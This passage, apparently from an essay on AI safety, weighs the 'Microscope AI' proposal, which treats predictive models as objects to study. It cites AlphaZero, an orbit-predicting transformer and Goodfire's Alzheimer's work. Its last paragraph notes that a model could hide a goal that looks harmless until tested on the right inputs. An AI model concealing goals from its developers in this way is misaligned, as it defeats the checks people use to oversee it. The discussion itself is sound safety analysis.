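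Training a model only to predict may also limit what researchers can find inside it. AlphaZero developed its new ideas by acting, though only on a chessboard, and it improved by trying moves nobody had shown it. A network trained to predict human games would be less likely to develop ideas that human players lack. The transformer that learned to predict orbits did so without learning anything like Newton's law, which suggests a similar limit in science.

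The safety proposal, Microscope AI, also depends on evidence about the model itself, which the scientific cases could do without. Goodfire's researchers tested fragment length on blood samples without using Pleiades, so it could still be a sign of Alzheimer's even if they are wrong about how the model makes its diagnoses. Microscope AI requires developers to know that the model isn't pursuing a goal, and blood samples and proofs about knots provide no evidence about that. Developers would have to rely on experiments on the network, where a hidden state can look harmless just because nobody has tested the network on the right inputs.
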